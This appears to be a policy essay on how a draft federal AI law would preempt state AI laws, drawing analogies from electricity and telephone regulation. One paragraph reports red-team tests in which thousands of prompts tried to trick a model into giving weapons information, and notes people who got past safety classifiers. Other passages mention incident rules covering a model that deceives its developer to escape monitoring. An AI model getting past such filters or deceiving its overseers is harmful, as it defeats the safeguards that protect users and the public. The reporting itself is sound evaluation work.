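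Section 121 of the June draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. This line is a good one to test because lawyers disagree so much about which laws it covers.

### Ten measures

Three of the ten laws below regulate developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, and both require large developers to keep an up-to-date ownership filing with the state. Illinois also requires outside audits.

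Two more California laws cover a wider range of companies. AB 2013 makes developers post a summary of the data they used to train a model, and it has no exemption for small companies. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to add a watermark (a label or hidden signal) to the images, audio and video their products generate.

The Texas law TRAIGA bans building an AI system in order to make sexual abuse images of children or unlawful deepfakes, and building one that poses as a child while describing sexual acts. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the law that xAI sued over, covers software that processes personal data and helps make important decisions about people. It places duties on both the companies that build such software and those that use it.

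Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates anyone who offers a chatbot to the public. They must make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools.

The deepfake law on the list is Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. It applies to people who spread the fakes. The hiring rule is California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which cover hiring among other things. Most of them govern businesses that use software to make these decisions, but one section covers businesses that train the software on personal information.

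### The two counts

If judges go by a law's aim, they would strike it down when its rules are directed at how companies develop models. If they go by its effect, they would also strike it down when companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. Judges can strike down one provision and leave the rest of a statute in force, so some of these laws would lose only some of their provisions.

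| State measure | By aim | By effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Falls | Falls | Its main duties concern how developers assess and release models |
| New York RAISE Act | Falls | Falls | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Falls | Falls | Same as SB 53, with audits |
| California AB 2013 | Falls | Falls | Its subject is training data |
| California automated-decision rules | Part falls | Part falls | One section covers training; the others cover use |
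| California SB 942 | Stands | Part falls | Software can usually add a watermark, but a published model may need one built in |
| Texas TRAIGA | Stands | Part falls | Its bans can reach the choice of what to train a model for |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Stands | Part falls | Some makers of decision software train their own models |
| Idaho chatbot act | Stands | Disputed | Operators can probably comply without retraining |
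| Minnesota election deepfake ban | Stands | Stands | It regulates people who spread deepfakes |

If laws are judged by their aim, five of the ten would lose something, and four of those would lose nearly everything. If they are judged by their effect, eight would lose something, or nine if Idaho's law also would. Only the Minnesota ban is safe under both tests.

The partial results for Texas and Colorado fall between the two most detailed arguments about the clause. Bullock thinks Section 121 would "almost certainly" displace both laws. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that most of the companies Colorado calls developers don't train models, though some makers of components might. That seems right. Colorado's rules for a résumé screener would survive if the firm built it around a licensed model. If the firm trained its own scoring model, a rule it could meet only by retraining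 would be at risk.

The newsletter concludes that Texas doesn't regulate model development, because the state's attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. But once a system is in use, Texas can penalize the company for having built it with a forbidden purpose. The June draft's definition of development includes choosing the objectives of training. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to produce abuse material has made that choice, and could argue that only the federal government may regulate it. The argument would be weak, and ordinary criminal law would still apply, but Congress could rule it out in one sentence.

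### What the sponsors thought they were displacing

The sponsors say in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt state laws including AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Their list and the count by aim each have five laws, but theirs includes the watermarking rule instead of the rules on automated decisions.

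The watermarking rule is a surprising choice because it seems to be aimed at what AI products produce. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the clause as reaching laws "specifically targeting" model development. The sponsors may have had published models in mind. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can add a watermark after the model makes the picture. If the company publishes the model's parameters, users can skip that step, so a lasting watermark would have to come from training. Neither the summary nor the newsletter explains which part of SB 942 the clause would override. A judge who saw the list might conclude that the sponsors wanted a broader clause than the newsletter describes.

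The narrower of the two clarifying sentences suggested for Section 121 would probably leave AB 2013 in force. It would count only laws whose terms require or forbid an act in the definition of development, and AB 2013 instead makes developers publish a summary of what they have already done. The sponsors want to displace the law because it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. To do that under the narrower sentence, Congress would have to add the disclosure of information about training to the definition.

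### Whether only the developer can make a chatbot safer

The gap between the two counts depends partly on the engineering question of how much safety work must happen during development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* contends that all the core safety work on a model happens then. A company that only licenses the model cannot see its training data or change its parameters, so in the advocacy group's view it cannot make the changes that matter. The group concludes that state laws against chatbots that encourage self-harm regulate development "by definition" and would be preempted.

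The group makes this argument to show that the draft is too broad. But a chatbot company suing Idaho would want to make the same argument, because it could win if judges judged the law by its effect. Anyone who wants these laws to survive therefore has a reason to check whether the argument is true.

Experiments with filters suggest that it is too strong. In early 2025 the developer Anthropic tested classifiers, separate programs that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back. Its researchers wrote 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model into giving dangerous information, mostly about weapons. The model's own safety training stopped only 14 percent of them. Adding the classifiers, without changing the underlying model, raised that to more than 95 percent. The system then refused slightly more harmless requests and used about 24 percent more computing power. In a later public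 trial, four people still got past the filters on all eight of the test's questions.

Dangerous advice to a teenager is harder to filter than a recipe for a weapon, because a conversation may become harmful over several hours without any single message that a filter would catch. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. It responded partly by changing the product, adding parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to a different model. It also updated the model, and in October it reported that the new version gave acceptable answers in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. Training helped, so the group is right that developers can do things that nobody else can.

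How this applies to a state law depends on what the law requires. The disclosures and account tools that Idaho requires are ordinary software. A protocol for suicidal users mostly requires the operator to detect certain conversations and respond to them, which a company can do without changing the model it rents. Idaho also protects a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the law. If a state instead required that a chatbot be incapable of encouraging self-harm, filters would not be enough. Retraining would not be enough either, as the remaining 9 percent of OpenAI's test conversations show, so a developer could not honestly say that retraining was the only way to comply.

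A simple test for such disputes would be whether a company that rents a model, with no access to its parameters, could comply with the state law and still offer its product. A company that trains its own model can add the same filters, notices and controls as a renter, so a rule that renters can meet never forces a developer to retrain. Congress could write this test into the statute. Idaho's law would very probably pass, while a rule about which data a developer may train on would fail. Judges would still need evidence about what filters can do. They would also need to know whether the renter may use a fine-tuning service sold by the developer, because fine-tuning changes the parameters. That question wouldn't matter if the renter had some other way to comply, which is the safer position for the states.

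Many filters are AI models, and under the June draft anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version. Idaho could require a chatbot operator to detect suicidal messages. But if it also specified how the operator must train the detector, it would be regulating the development of an AI model, even though the rule was about a safety feature in a finished product.

Updates cause a similar problem. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that advanced models keep changing after release through fine-tuning and system updates, which makes it hard to say where development ends. If a chatbot harms a child in Boise and Idaho orders the company to correct the model, the order seems to fall on the state's side because it concerns a deployed product. But the correction would change the model's parameters, and the draft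 would treat the result as a new model that has not yet been deployed, so the state would be regulating development. Idaho could avoid the problem by ordering the company to correct the chatbot by any effective means.

### A bias rule whose evidence is in the training records

Americans for Responsible Innovation separately argues that a rejected job applicant will rarely find proof of intent to discriminate, because few companies set out to build a biased hiring tool. The group says the only evidence that software treated people differently by race, sex or disability is in records that developers control, and that nobody can remove the bias without changing the model.

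The claim about evidence is only partly true. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get regular audits for bias, and the auditors work mainly from results. Suppose a tool passes 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Women then pass at 0.6 times the rate of men, and under a long-used federal rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The auditor can find this without training records. Researchers can also test a model from outside. In 2024 a team at the University of Washington gave three language models résumés that differed in the applicants' names, and the models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests.

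A hiring tool's results can show that it treats groups differently, but they often don't show why. Showing a difference also requires data on many applicants, which one rejected person won't have. Training records can show, for example, whether the developer trained the tool to copy a company's past hiring decisions, or knew about the problem and released the tool anyway. A state might therefore require makers of hiring software to keep their training records for some years and give them to the attorney general on request.

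Judges who go by a law's aim would probably find this rule preempted for any company that trains its own model, because it concerns the same subject as AB 2013. Investigators could still ask for whatever records existed, because the June draft leaves in place the general laws that let an attorney general demand documents and a person who sues obtain evidence. But the state could no longer make companies create or keep those records in advance. The draft's federal duties would not fill that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes large frontier developers keep audit reports and supporting materials for five years, but those audits are about catastrophic risk. Congress could exempt state recordkeeping rules meant for discrimination cases, or write a federal rule with the same purpose.

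The group has a better case on removing bias. An employer can strip names and addresses from résumés before the model reads them, but other details, such as a college or a sports team, may still reveal an applicant's background. The employer also can't correct the results by giving each race its own passing score, because federal civil rights law has forbidden that since 1991. If the bias remains, someone has to change the model or stop using the tool.

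States can still act on the employer's side of the line. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against applicants. An employer can comply by choosing a different tool or by using none. The rule may push software makers to retrain their models, but it doesn't require employers to train anything, so the rule should survive under either reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a complete ban on AI in employment a blunt and unlikely measure. A rule against biased tools is much less blunt, and it leaves software makers to decide whether to retrain their models.

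### Fears about other state laws

In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation released an open letter against the draft, signed by more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes them on the kinds of law they expected to lose: measures on models trained with copyrighted works or child abuse content, rules against discrimination toward workers and homebuyers, and privacy protections.

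Much of this would remain in force. Possessing child abuse images is a crime whether or not someone trains a model on them. Copyright is already mostly federal, so states have little power over it to lose. Trahan's office lists laws on both subjects, and on civil rights and consumer privacy, among the general laws that the draft would preserve. But the lawmakers are right about measures written specifically for AI. Although the draft would leave a general privacy statute in place, it would override a rule on training AI with personal data, like the one in California's regulations, and a requirement that developers screen their training data for abuse images.

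The letter also objects that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. This is wrong for catastrophic risk, where the draft has a detailed federal framework, but fair for bias and privacy, where it would remove any state rules on model development without replacing them.

### How far ten laws represent the rest

These ten laws are a poor sample of state AI legislation because most of them were chosen for being well known or disputed. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research center that usually favors light regulation, looked at a broader set of state bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, published on Truth on the Market. It sorted them into a model layer, which regulates how developers design, train or evaluate the core software, and a use layer, which governs what people and organizations do with AI systems. About three-quarters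 of the bills mainly concerned uses, and the center concluded that a federal law limited to models would probably leave most state laws in place in some form.

The finding fits the earlier count of 107 state laws from 2024, most of which covered narrow uses. It is a fair reply to the claim that the development line would eliminate state AI law. But a share of bills does not measure importance, since SB 53 counts the same as a bill that would regulate one use of AI in one kind of office. Some of the bills are also only proposals, and most state bills never become law.

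The share of state AI laws that a preemption clause would affect can depend heavily on which laws are counted. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* analyzed 276 enacted bills and deliberately included those with only a loose connection to AI, such as budgets that fund AI research. No preemption clause under discussion would affect a research budget, so including such bills makes the share of laws at risk look smaller. A list limited to rules for private companies makes it look larger.

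The center cautions that a liability law about a use of AI, such as fraud, can work as a rule on design. Suppose a state makes the developer of a model jointly and severally liable for frauds that people commit with it, so that a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the defendants. If a swindler uses a chatbot to take $40,000 from a retiree and disappears, the developer owes the full $40,000. A researcher sorting bills by topic would classify this one as regulating a use, but the center argues that developers would have to change how they build their systems to avoid paying.

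That is convincing for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer has no control over them after release. It is less convincing for a chatbot that the developer runs itself, because the developer can watch for fraud and close accounts without changing the model. This matters because changes to liability are one of the three main approaches to private companies that *The State of State AI* (Rice, 2025) identified in the state bills of 2025, along with rules for sensitive uses and rules for particular technologies. A drafter can't sort a liability bill by its title, and has to ask who pays and what that company could do to avoid paying. The renter test from the chatbot dispute doesn't help much here, since such a law may apply only to developers.

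### What would replace the frontier laws

Federal law would displace the three frontier laws under either reading, so the effect of losing them depends mainly on the quality of the federal replacement. The June draft borrowed heavily from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two and found several differences, and this table shows the clearest ones.

| | California | New York | Illinois | June draft |
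|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors |
| Ownership filings | No | Yes | Yes | No |

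The Forum thinks the draft's fines may be weaker than the states', because the state laws don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But the draft's fines could be larger for a long violation. A developer that went 30 days without hiring an auditor could owe $30 million under the draft, while a state could collect far less if it treated the whole lapse as a single first violation.

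The draft is weaker in other places. Companies with $50 million or less in revenue would be exempt from its duties even if they trained a frontier model, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify the largest developers. Unlike California and Illinois, the draft wouldn't require companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Its definition of a serious incident is broader in that nobody has to have been harmed, but it omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

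One benefit to weigh against these losses is that a federal agency could enforce the quality of safety plans and audits. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. He expects a related problem in Illinois, where developers would choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, giving auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety plans and revoke a bad auditor's license, which would be an improvement if the department used these powers.

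The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives fixed several of the weaknesses. Its rules for reporting on new models and incidents cover every company that has trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. It also adds deception by a model to the definition of an incident.

### Running the same test on the July bill

The FRONTIER Act replaced the development line with a short list of subjects connected with catastrophic risk. If judges read the clause as its sponsors intend, the three frontier laws would lose their main provisions and the other seven would stand. AB 2013 would survive because its summaries of training data are not about catastrophic risk. An explicit exemption for laws that protect minors also protects Idaho's chatbot law and the Texas bans on sexual content involving children. The frontier laws would keep some provisions that are not on the list, including the ownership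 filings in New York and Illinois and the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois.

The total is three whether a judge looks at aim or effect, because the answer no longer depends on whether a company can comply without retraining. However, the bill would do less for companies that want a single set of rules. A startup would still have to post its training-data summary in California and follow Colorado's rules on decision software.

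Congress can also write the results of such a test into the statute. When it amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1996 to displace certain state laws, it named one provision of Massachusetts law and one of California law that would stay in force. An AI bill could likewise say that it displaces SB 53's reporting duties but not Idaho's chatbot act. The bill would also need a general rule, with the named laws as examples, because a state can repeal a law and pass a similar one under a new number, as Colorado did this year.

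## Sharing authority where both governments have a claim

Even a carefully worded preemption clause leaves some activities that both governments have good reason to regulate. If Idaho orders a company to correct a harmful chatbot, for example, the company may have to change a model that a federal agency has already tested. Electricity regulation has many such overlaps. In a case about one of them, a store's promise to use less power on a hot afternoon, the Supreme Court explained in detail how far federal authority extends.

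### Paying customers to use less power

On very hot days, wholesale market operators have to call on inefficient plants that sit idle most of the year, and the wholesale price climbs. Homes and shops keep their air conditioners running anyway, partly because many state regulators require steady retail prices. In the early 2000s, operators began paying customers to use less power, a practice known as demand response. Factories and large stores offer reductions directly, while companies called aggregators combine the offers of many smaller users. The operator ranks these offers alongside the power plants' bids and accepts the cheapest first.

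Both governments have a claim to regulate the customer's offer. The customer buys its power at retail, which the state regulates, but its offer helps set the wholesale price, which FERC regulates.

The Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) explains the payments with an auction in which four plants bid $10, $20, $30 and $40 a unit, and every accepted bidder receives the highest accepted bid. Suppose each plant can supply 100 units and the utilities need 310.

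- Without demand response, the operator needs ten units from the $40 plant. It pays $40 for all 310 units, or $12,400.
- If a store offers to give up ten units for $35 each, the operator no longer needs the fourth plant. It pays $35 for 300 units of power and for the store's ten, or $10,850. The utilities buy only 300 units, so each costs them about $36.17.

A larger cut can raise the price per unit for the remaining buyers. If the utilities needed 400 units and customers gave up 100 of them at $35 each, the total bill would fall from $16,000 to $14,000. But the utilities would spread that bill over only 300 units, so each would cost them about $46.67 instead of $40. FERC's 2011 rule, Order No. 745, therefore requires operators to pay customers the full wholesale price only when the cut passes a "net benefits test" of whether the remaining buyers save money.

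Critics said even this was too generous. The store receives $350 and also avoids buying ten units from its utility. If the retail price is $10 a unit, the store gains $450 in total, while a plant supplying the same ten units gets $350 and must pay for fuel. The critics wanted operators to subtract the retail price and pay the store $25 a unit. FERC replied that a unit saved is worth as much to the wholesale market as a unit generated, and that full payment would help customers overcome obstacles such as a lack of equipment.

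### The Court's test

A trade group of power generators challenged the rule, and in 2014 a federal appeals court struck it down because it regulated the retail market. The Supreme Court reversed 6 to 2, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan that tested FERC's authority in three steps.

The Court first asked whether the payments directly affect wholesale rates. The Federal Power Act gives FERC power over practices "affecting" those rates, but almost anything affects them a little, including steel prices and plant workers' wages, so the Court limited the word to direct effects. Demand response easily qualified, because operators accept a customer's offer only when it displaces a more expensive one.

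Next the Court asked whether FERC had regulated retail sales, which the Act forbids no matter how much doing so would affect wholesale prices. FERC could not, for instance, order every consumer to buy a set amount of electricity. The generators argued that the rule effectively raised retail prices. They said that if a factory pays $10 for a unit and could have earned $5 by not using it, the unit really costs $15. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a passenger who paid $400 for a ticket on an overbooked flight and turned down $300 to take a later plane would not say that the flight cost $700.

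FERC's rule governed only the wholesale auction, and FERC justified it only by its benefits to the wholesale market. The Court therefore found the rule's side effects on retail customers "of no legal consequence". It had used similar reasoning to protect state authority in *ONEOK* the year before, when it considered what the state antitrust laws were aimed at.

Finally, the Court considered what would happen if the generators were right. States cannot regulate bids in a wholesale auction, so if FERC could not either, nobody could. The programs would have to end, because the Act requires FERC to review every wholesale market rule. Congress had passed the Act to eliminate such gaps in regulation.

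Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He accepted the argument about effective prices and thought that the rule regulated retail sales. The majority's answer is persuasive as a reading of the word "rate", but the rule plainly aimed to change how much power retail customers bought at certain hours. Under the test, a federal regulator can greatly influence matters left to the states, as long as it acts through something within its own authority.

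An AI statute could adopt the same test. If a federal agency with authority over model development required developers to supply a self-harm filter with every model they license, the rule would affect nearly every chatbot in the country. But it would regulate only what developers do, so it would probably pass. A rule requiring schools to buy particular tutoring apps would fail. The second step of the test depends on the Federal Power Act's express exclusion of retail sales, so an AI statute would need a similar sentence about the use of AI for courts to protect the states in this way.

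### A veto for the states, and then none

FERC's 2011 rule kept a provision of a 2008 order that lets state regulators bar their retail customers from making demand response offers in the wholesale market. FERC believed it could override such bans but chose not to. The Supreme Court called the result "a program of cooperative federalism, in which the States retain the last word". More than a dozen states have used this veto, so whether a factory can earn money from such offers depends partly on which state it is in.

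Ten years later FERC refused to give states the same choice over batteries. A battery can take power from the grid when prices are low and sell it back when they are high. Order No. 841, issued in 2018, told wholesale market operators to write rules that let batteries and other storage compete. It covered batteries on local distribution lines and on customers' premises, which can reach the wholesale market only through wires that the states regulate.

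State utility commissions and several groups of utilities sued. They supported the order's goal but wanted states to be able to keep local batteries out. But the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Rhode Island filed a brief supporting FERC.

The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the order in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020), using the three steps from the demand response case. The order's effect on wholesale prices was direct, because more storage means more competition and lower prices. The order would bring more batteries onto local wires, but it did not regulate the wires. The utilities pointed out that the Supreme Court had praised the earlier veto. The judges replied that the Supreme Court's ruling had not depended on the veto, and that FERC only had to explain why it was doing something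 different. FERC had found that the gains from competition outweighed the extra work for states. It had also distinguished wholesale sales by batteries from demand response bids, since a store that cuts back its use isn't selling power.

The decision lists what states can still do. They can:

- set safety and reliability rules for local wires;
- require permits and connection agreements;
- make a battery's owner choose between selling in the state's programs and selling at wholesale.

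FERC also left states free to assign the costs of running their systems. But states cannot ban all local batteries from the wholesale market, or refuse ordinary retail service to customers who take part in it. The court expected more lawsuits about the cases in between. For example, if a state required a $50,000 engineering study before anyone could connect a $10,000 home battery, a judge would have to decide whether the requirement was a safety rule or a ban.

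FERC chose to give states a veto over demand response but not over storage. If Congress wants states to be able to refuse a federal AI program, it should put the veto in the statute. Otherwise each new administration can decide whether to offer it.

### Paying nuclear plants for clean power

In the dispute over nuclear plants, states acted first, and companies accused them of intruding on FERC's jurisdiction. New York and Illinois feared that nuclear plants would close because they could not compete with cheap natural gas, and that plants burning fossil fuels would replace them. In 2016 both states created zero-emission credits. A plant earns one credit for each megawatt-hour it generates without carbon emissions. In New York, a state energy agency buys the credits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Affirms New York's Zero Emissions Credit Program* (2018). Illinois requires its utilities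 to buy them.

The Illinois credit looked a lot like the Maryland contract that the Supreme Court struck down in *Hughes*, because the payment fell as wholesale prices rose. The state set the initial price at $16.50 per megawatt-hour, based on an estimate of the climate damage avoided, and reduced it by a dollar for each dollar that an index of wholesale prices rose above $31.40. At an index of $35.40, for example, the credit would fall to $12.50.

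Easterbrook (2018) nevertheless upheld the program for a unanimous panel in *Electric Power Supply Association v. Star*. Unlike Maryland's plant, an Illinois plant earned its credits by generating power, whether its owner sold that power in the auction or by private contract. The index was also an average, so it did not set the price the plant received for any particular sale.

In *Coalition for Competitive Electricity v. Zibelman*, the Second Circuit reached the same result for New York two weeks later. The challengers argued that a state may not tie a payment to wholesale prices, but the court answered that *Hughes* forbids tying it to participation in the wholesale market, which New York had not done. The plants' owners had chosen to sell their output at wholesale. In April 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Electric Power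 Supply Association v. Star*.

The distinction is somewhat formal, but it gives state legislatures a rule they can follow. A state may pay for something it has the power to regulate, such as clean generation, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the sale. A state could similarly pay AI developers who let outside experts test their models, without making the payment depend on a release decision that a federal agency controls.

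After the states won in court, FERC still regulated the auctions in which the subsidized plants competed. In December 2019 it ordered PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region, to make many subsidized plants bid as though they had no subsidy. A plant that bid higher might fail to sell its capacity, and customers could then pay for it through the state program while also paying another plant through the auction. After FERC's leadership changed, PJM proposed dropping most of the rule, and the new version took effect in 2021 when the commissioners split 2 to 2. A federal agency can therefore take away much of the value of a state program even when the program is lawful.

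### Joint boards

The 1935 Act lets federal and state regulators decide some matters together, which would have suited some of these disputes. Section 209 allows FERC to refer any matter under its electricity powers to a board with members from each affected state. Each state's utility commission nominates that state's members, and FERC decides what force the board's decisions have. FERC may also hold joint hearings with state commissions, share information with them and lend them experts.

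FERC has rarely convened these boards. In the clearest example, Congress ordered it in 2005 to set up regional boards to study how grid operators choose which plants to run. The boards reported in 2006, and their conclusions were only advisory. In 2021, eighty-six years after the Act, FERC and the state commissions formed a task force on transmission under the same section. FERC called it the first of its kind. All of FERC's commissioners sat on it with ten state commissioners. They discussed how to plan and pay for new lines but could not issue binding decisions.

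One likely reason for this record is that the Act makes referrals optional. An agency that refers a case gives up time and some control, so it has little incentive to refer one.

Telephone regulation supports this explanation. Because the same wire carries local and long-distance calls, phone companies divide the cost of their networks between federal and state regulation. Since 1971 Congress has required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refer changes in how they do this to a joint board of three FCC commissioners and four state commissioners. In 1996 Congress also required the FCC to refer its plans for subsidizing phone service in poor and rural areas to a joint board, which had nine months to make recommendations. The board met its deadline, and the FCC adopted a program the following year. The recommendations do not bind the FCC, but it has to wait for them and respond.

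### Bright lines or shared authority

Legal scholars disagree about what the recent electricity cases have done to the bright line that the Court described in the Colton case. Lyons (2016), in *Protecting States in the Brave New World of Energy Federalism*, sees a "quiet revolution". He argues that courts treated federal and state authority as entirely separate for decades. After *ONEOK*, *Hughes* and the demand response case, he thinks the two overlap, so that both governments may regulate some of the same activities. Lyons welcomes the change. Power companies once served a single area under state supervision, but they now trade in fast-changing regional markets, and he expects regulators to adapt better if they don't have to stay strictly on one side of an old line.

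He also sees a disadvantage for the states. A state that could once ask a judge to keep FERC out of its jurisdiction will more often have to bargain with FERC, which usually has the stronger position. He suggests that states use their own regulatory powers as leverage, take part in FERC's proceedings, lobby Congress and work through regional bodies. He also wants new forums where federal and state officials can negotiate.

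Even before these cases, Osofsky and Wiseman (2013), in *Dynamic Energy Federalism*, thought that asking whether an issue was federal or state was too narrow. They start with a June 2012 storm that cut off power to more than three million people in and around Washington, D.C. Pepco, the utility that drew most of the blame, answered to a national reliability organization and to Maryland's state regulators, who had fined it for earlier outages. They describe many parts of energy regulation as both overlapping and fragmented, so several bodies have some authority but none has enough. They recommend creating any missing authority, reducing fragmentation, and giving companies and the public a voice without letting the companies take over.

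Matthew Christiansen and Joshua Macey defend the older view in a 2021 Harvard Law Review article, *Long Live the Federal Power Act's Bright Line*. They argue that the recent cases kept the federal and state spheres separate and that courts should go on enforcing that separation. On this view, courts have accepted that each government's rules will affect the other's sphere, but they haven't let either government regulate there.

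This seems closer to what the courts wrote about electricity sales. In the demand response case, the Court said that any state attempt to oversee wholesale bids would be preempted, just as FERC could not set a retail rate. Each government controlled a different part of the same transaction. *ONEOK* is better evidence for Lyons, because FERC and a state court could both penalize the same false price report. Lyons is also convincing that courts now tolerate large side effects, so a state that dislikes them has to persuade FERC or Congress. The question of who controls the connection of large data centers to the grid has revived the argument.

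Whether to share authority over AI depends partly on how much a second regulator would add. Two regulators setting one price would mostly cause confusion, as the Court feared in the Attleboro case. But a federal agency that tests a model before release may miss a fault that a state discovers in a chatbot a year later. The safety of AI products therefore suits shared authority better than electricity pricing does. Developers would still need to know which regulator has the final say on a given question.

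### Five ways to share authority over AI

Suppose Congress required chatbot operators to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, and Ohio also wanted a trained person to review those conversations within an hour. The table shows what Ohio could do under each of five devices if Congress adopted only that one.

| Device | What Ohio could do |
|---|---|
| Federal floor | Enforce its review rule in addition to the federal duty |
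| State opt-out | Keep federally approved chatbots out of a setting such as its schools |
| State enforcement of federal standards | Sue companies that ignore the crisis-line duty, but not require the review |
| Waiver | Ask a federal agency for permission to enforce its review rule |
| Joint board | Argue for a national review rule, with a seat or through another state's member |

A federal floor gives Ohio the most freedom but companies the least uniformity. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) recommends a floor modeled on the Clean Air Act, under which the federal government sets national standards and states write plans to meet or exceed them. Hung suggests federal minimums for accountability, nondiscrimination and explainability, here meaning that people can find out why a system made a decision about them. States could then add rules for local conditions.

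The comparison with air pollution is imperfect because regulators in every state measure ozone in the same units, so they can easily tell whether a plan meets the national standard, but explainability has no such unit. A federal floor for AI would work better if it consisted of specific duties, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. Some agency would also have to raise the floor as models improve. Congress could still standardize a few things nationally, such as the format of an incident report, so that companies don't have to file the same facts in fifty ways.

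Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* describes a stricter arrangement called conditional preemption. Federal law displaces a state's law unless the state joins the federal program, usually by adopting federal standards or obtaining a waiver. If the state declines, the federal government regulates directly. Hung uses the same term for his floor, so a drafter should say which one is meant. Workplace safety already works much like this. About twenty states run their own inspection programs for private employers, with rules at least as effective as the federal ones, and federal inspectors cover the other states. The arrangement needs a federal agency that can regulate when a state doesn't join, and no agency now has the staff or the legal power to do that for AI.

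### When an opt-out makes sense

Letting states opt out of a federal law makes more sense when the law permits something than when it protects people. If Congress required chatbots to have a crisis line and let Ohio opt out, teenagers there could lose a safeguard. But if Congress allowed companies to sell any federally tested tutoring app to schools nationwide, Ohio might reasonably want to keep some of those apps out of its classrooms.

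The activity also has to be divisible by state. Demand response can be divided this way because each store and meter has an address, and so can a school's choice of software. Training a model can't, so if Ohio opted out of a federal rule on training, it could end up deciding for the other states too.

A statute could settle in advance several questions that FERC and the courts had to work out. It could name the state body that decides whether to opt out and say whether the federal program applies until that body acts. If Congress doesn't let states opt out, as FERC didn't for batteries, the statute should list the powers that states keep and forbid them from using those powers to impose a ban with the same effect.

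### Letting states enforce federal standards

States can also enforce federal rules. Rubenstein notes that state attorneys general can already sue under several federal consumer and environmental laws. This adds staff to the federal effort and lets states act if a federal agency neglects the law or grows too close to the industry. Companies have a single set of duties, though they may face many enforcers.

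The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 shows how federal and state governments can share enforcement. A state attorney general may sue over a violation but must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and the commission may join the case. If the commission is already suing a company over a violation, a state cannot bring its own suit against that company over the same violation. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million over claims that YouTube had collected children's data illegally. The commission received $136 million, and New York, which had investigated alongside it, received $34 million.

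State attorneys general could also sue under the June draft of the Great American AI Act. They could easily collect a chatbot's answers as evidence, but for them to get a developer's test results, Congress would have to let the federal agency share them under rules that protect trade secrets and dangerous information. The standards also have to be specific. If a statute required only "reasonable" safety, each of the fifty attorneys general could develop a different version of it in court, and companies would again face requirements that vary by state, even under a federal law.

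Congress can invite states to enforce federal rules but can't order them to. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. Congress usually offers states money instead, and Rubenstein explains that the conditions attached to it must be clear, related to the purpose of the grant, and not coercive. He doubts that a White House plan to restrict AI funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules would be clear enough, since the plan doesn't define "burdensome."

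### Waivers

Under a waiver system, a state that wants its own rule must ask the federal government for permission. Hung points to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, in which states can get waivers from the usual requirements. He thinks that AI waivers could let states try new safeguards against bias in hiring or predictive policing, and that the results could inform national policy.

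A waiver produces useful evidence only if the state has to measure something. In the example above, Ohio could report how many conversations its reviewers saw, how often they intervened, and what the rule cost small operators. The waiver could expire after a few years unless the results justified keeping it.

The main danger of waivers is that they depend on who is president. Rubenstein warns that an administration can use an application or renewal to extract concessions, and that new presidents often have different priorities. A statute can reduce this risk by limiting the agency's discretion. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to grant California's request for its own car standards unless it finds one of three defects, such as an arbitrary conclusion by the state that its standards protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. Other states may copy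 California's standards but may not write their own.

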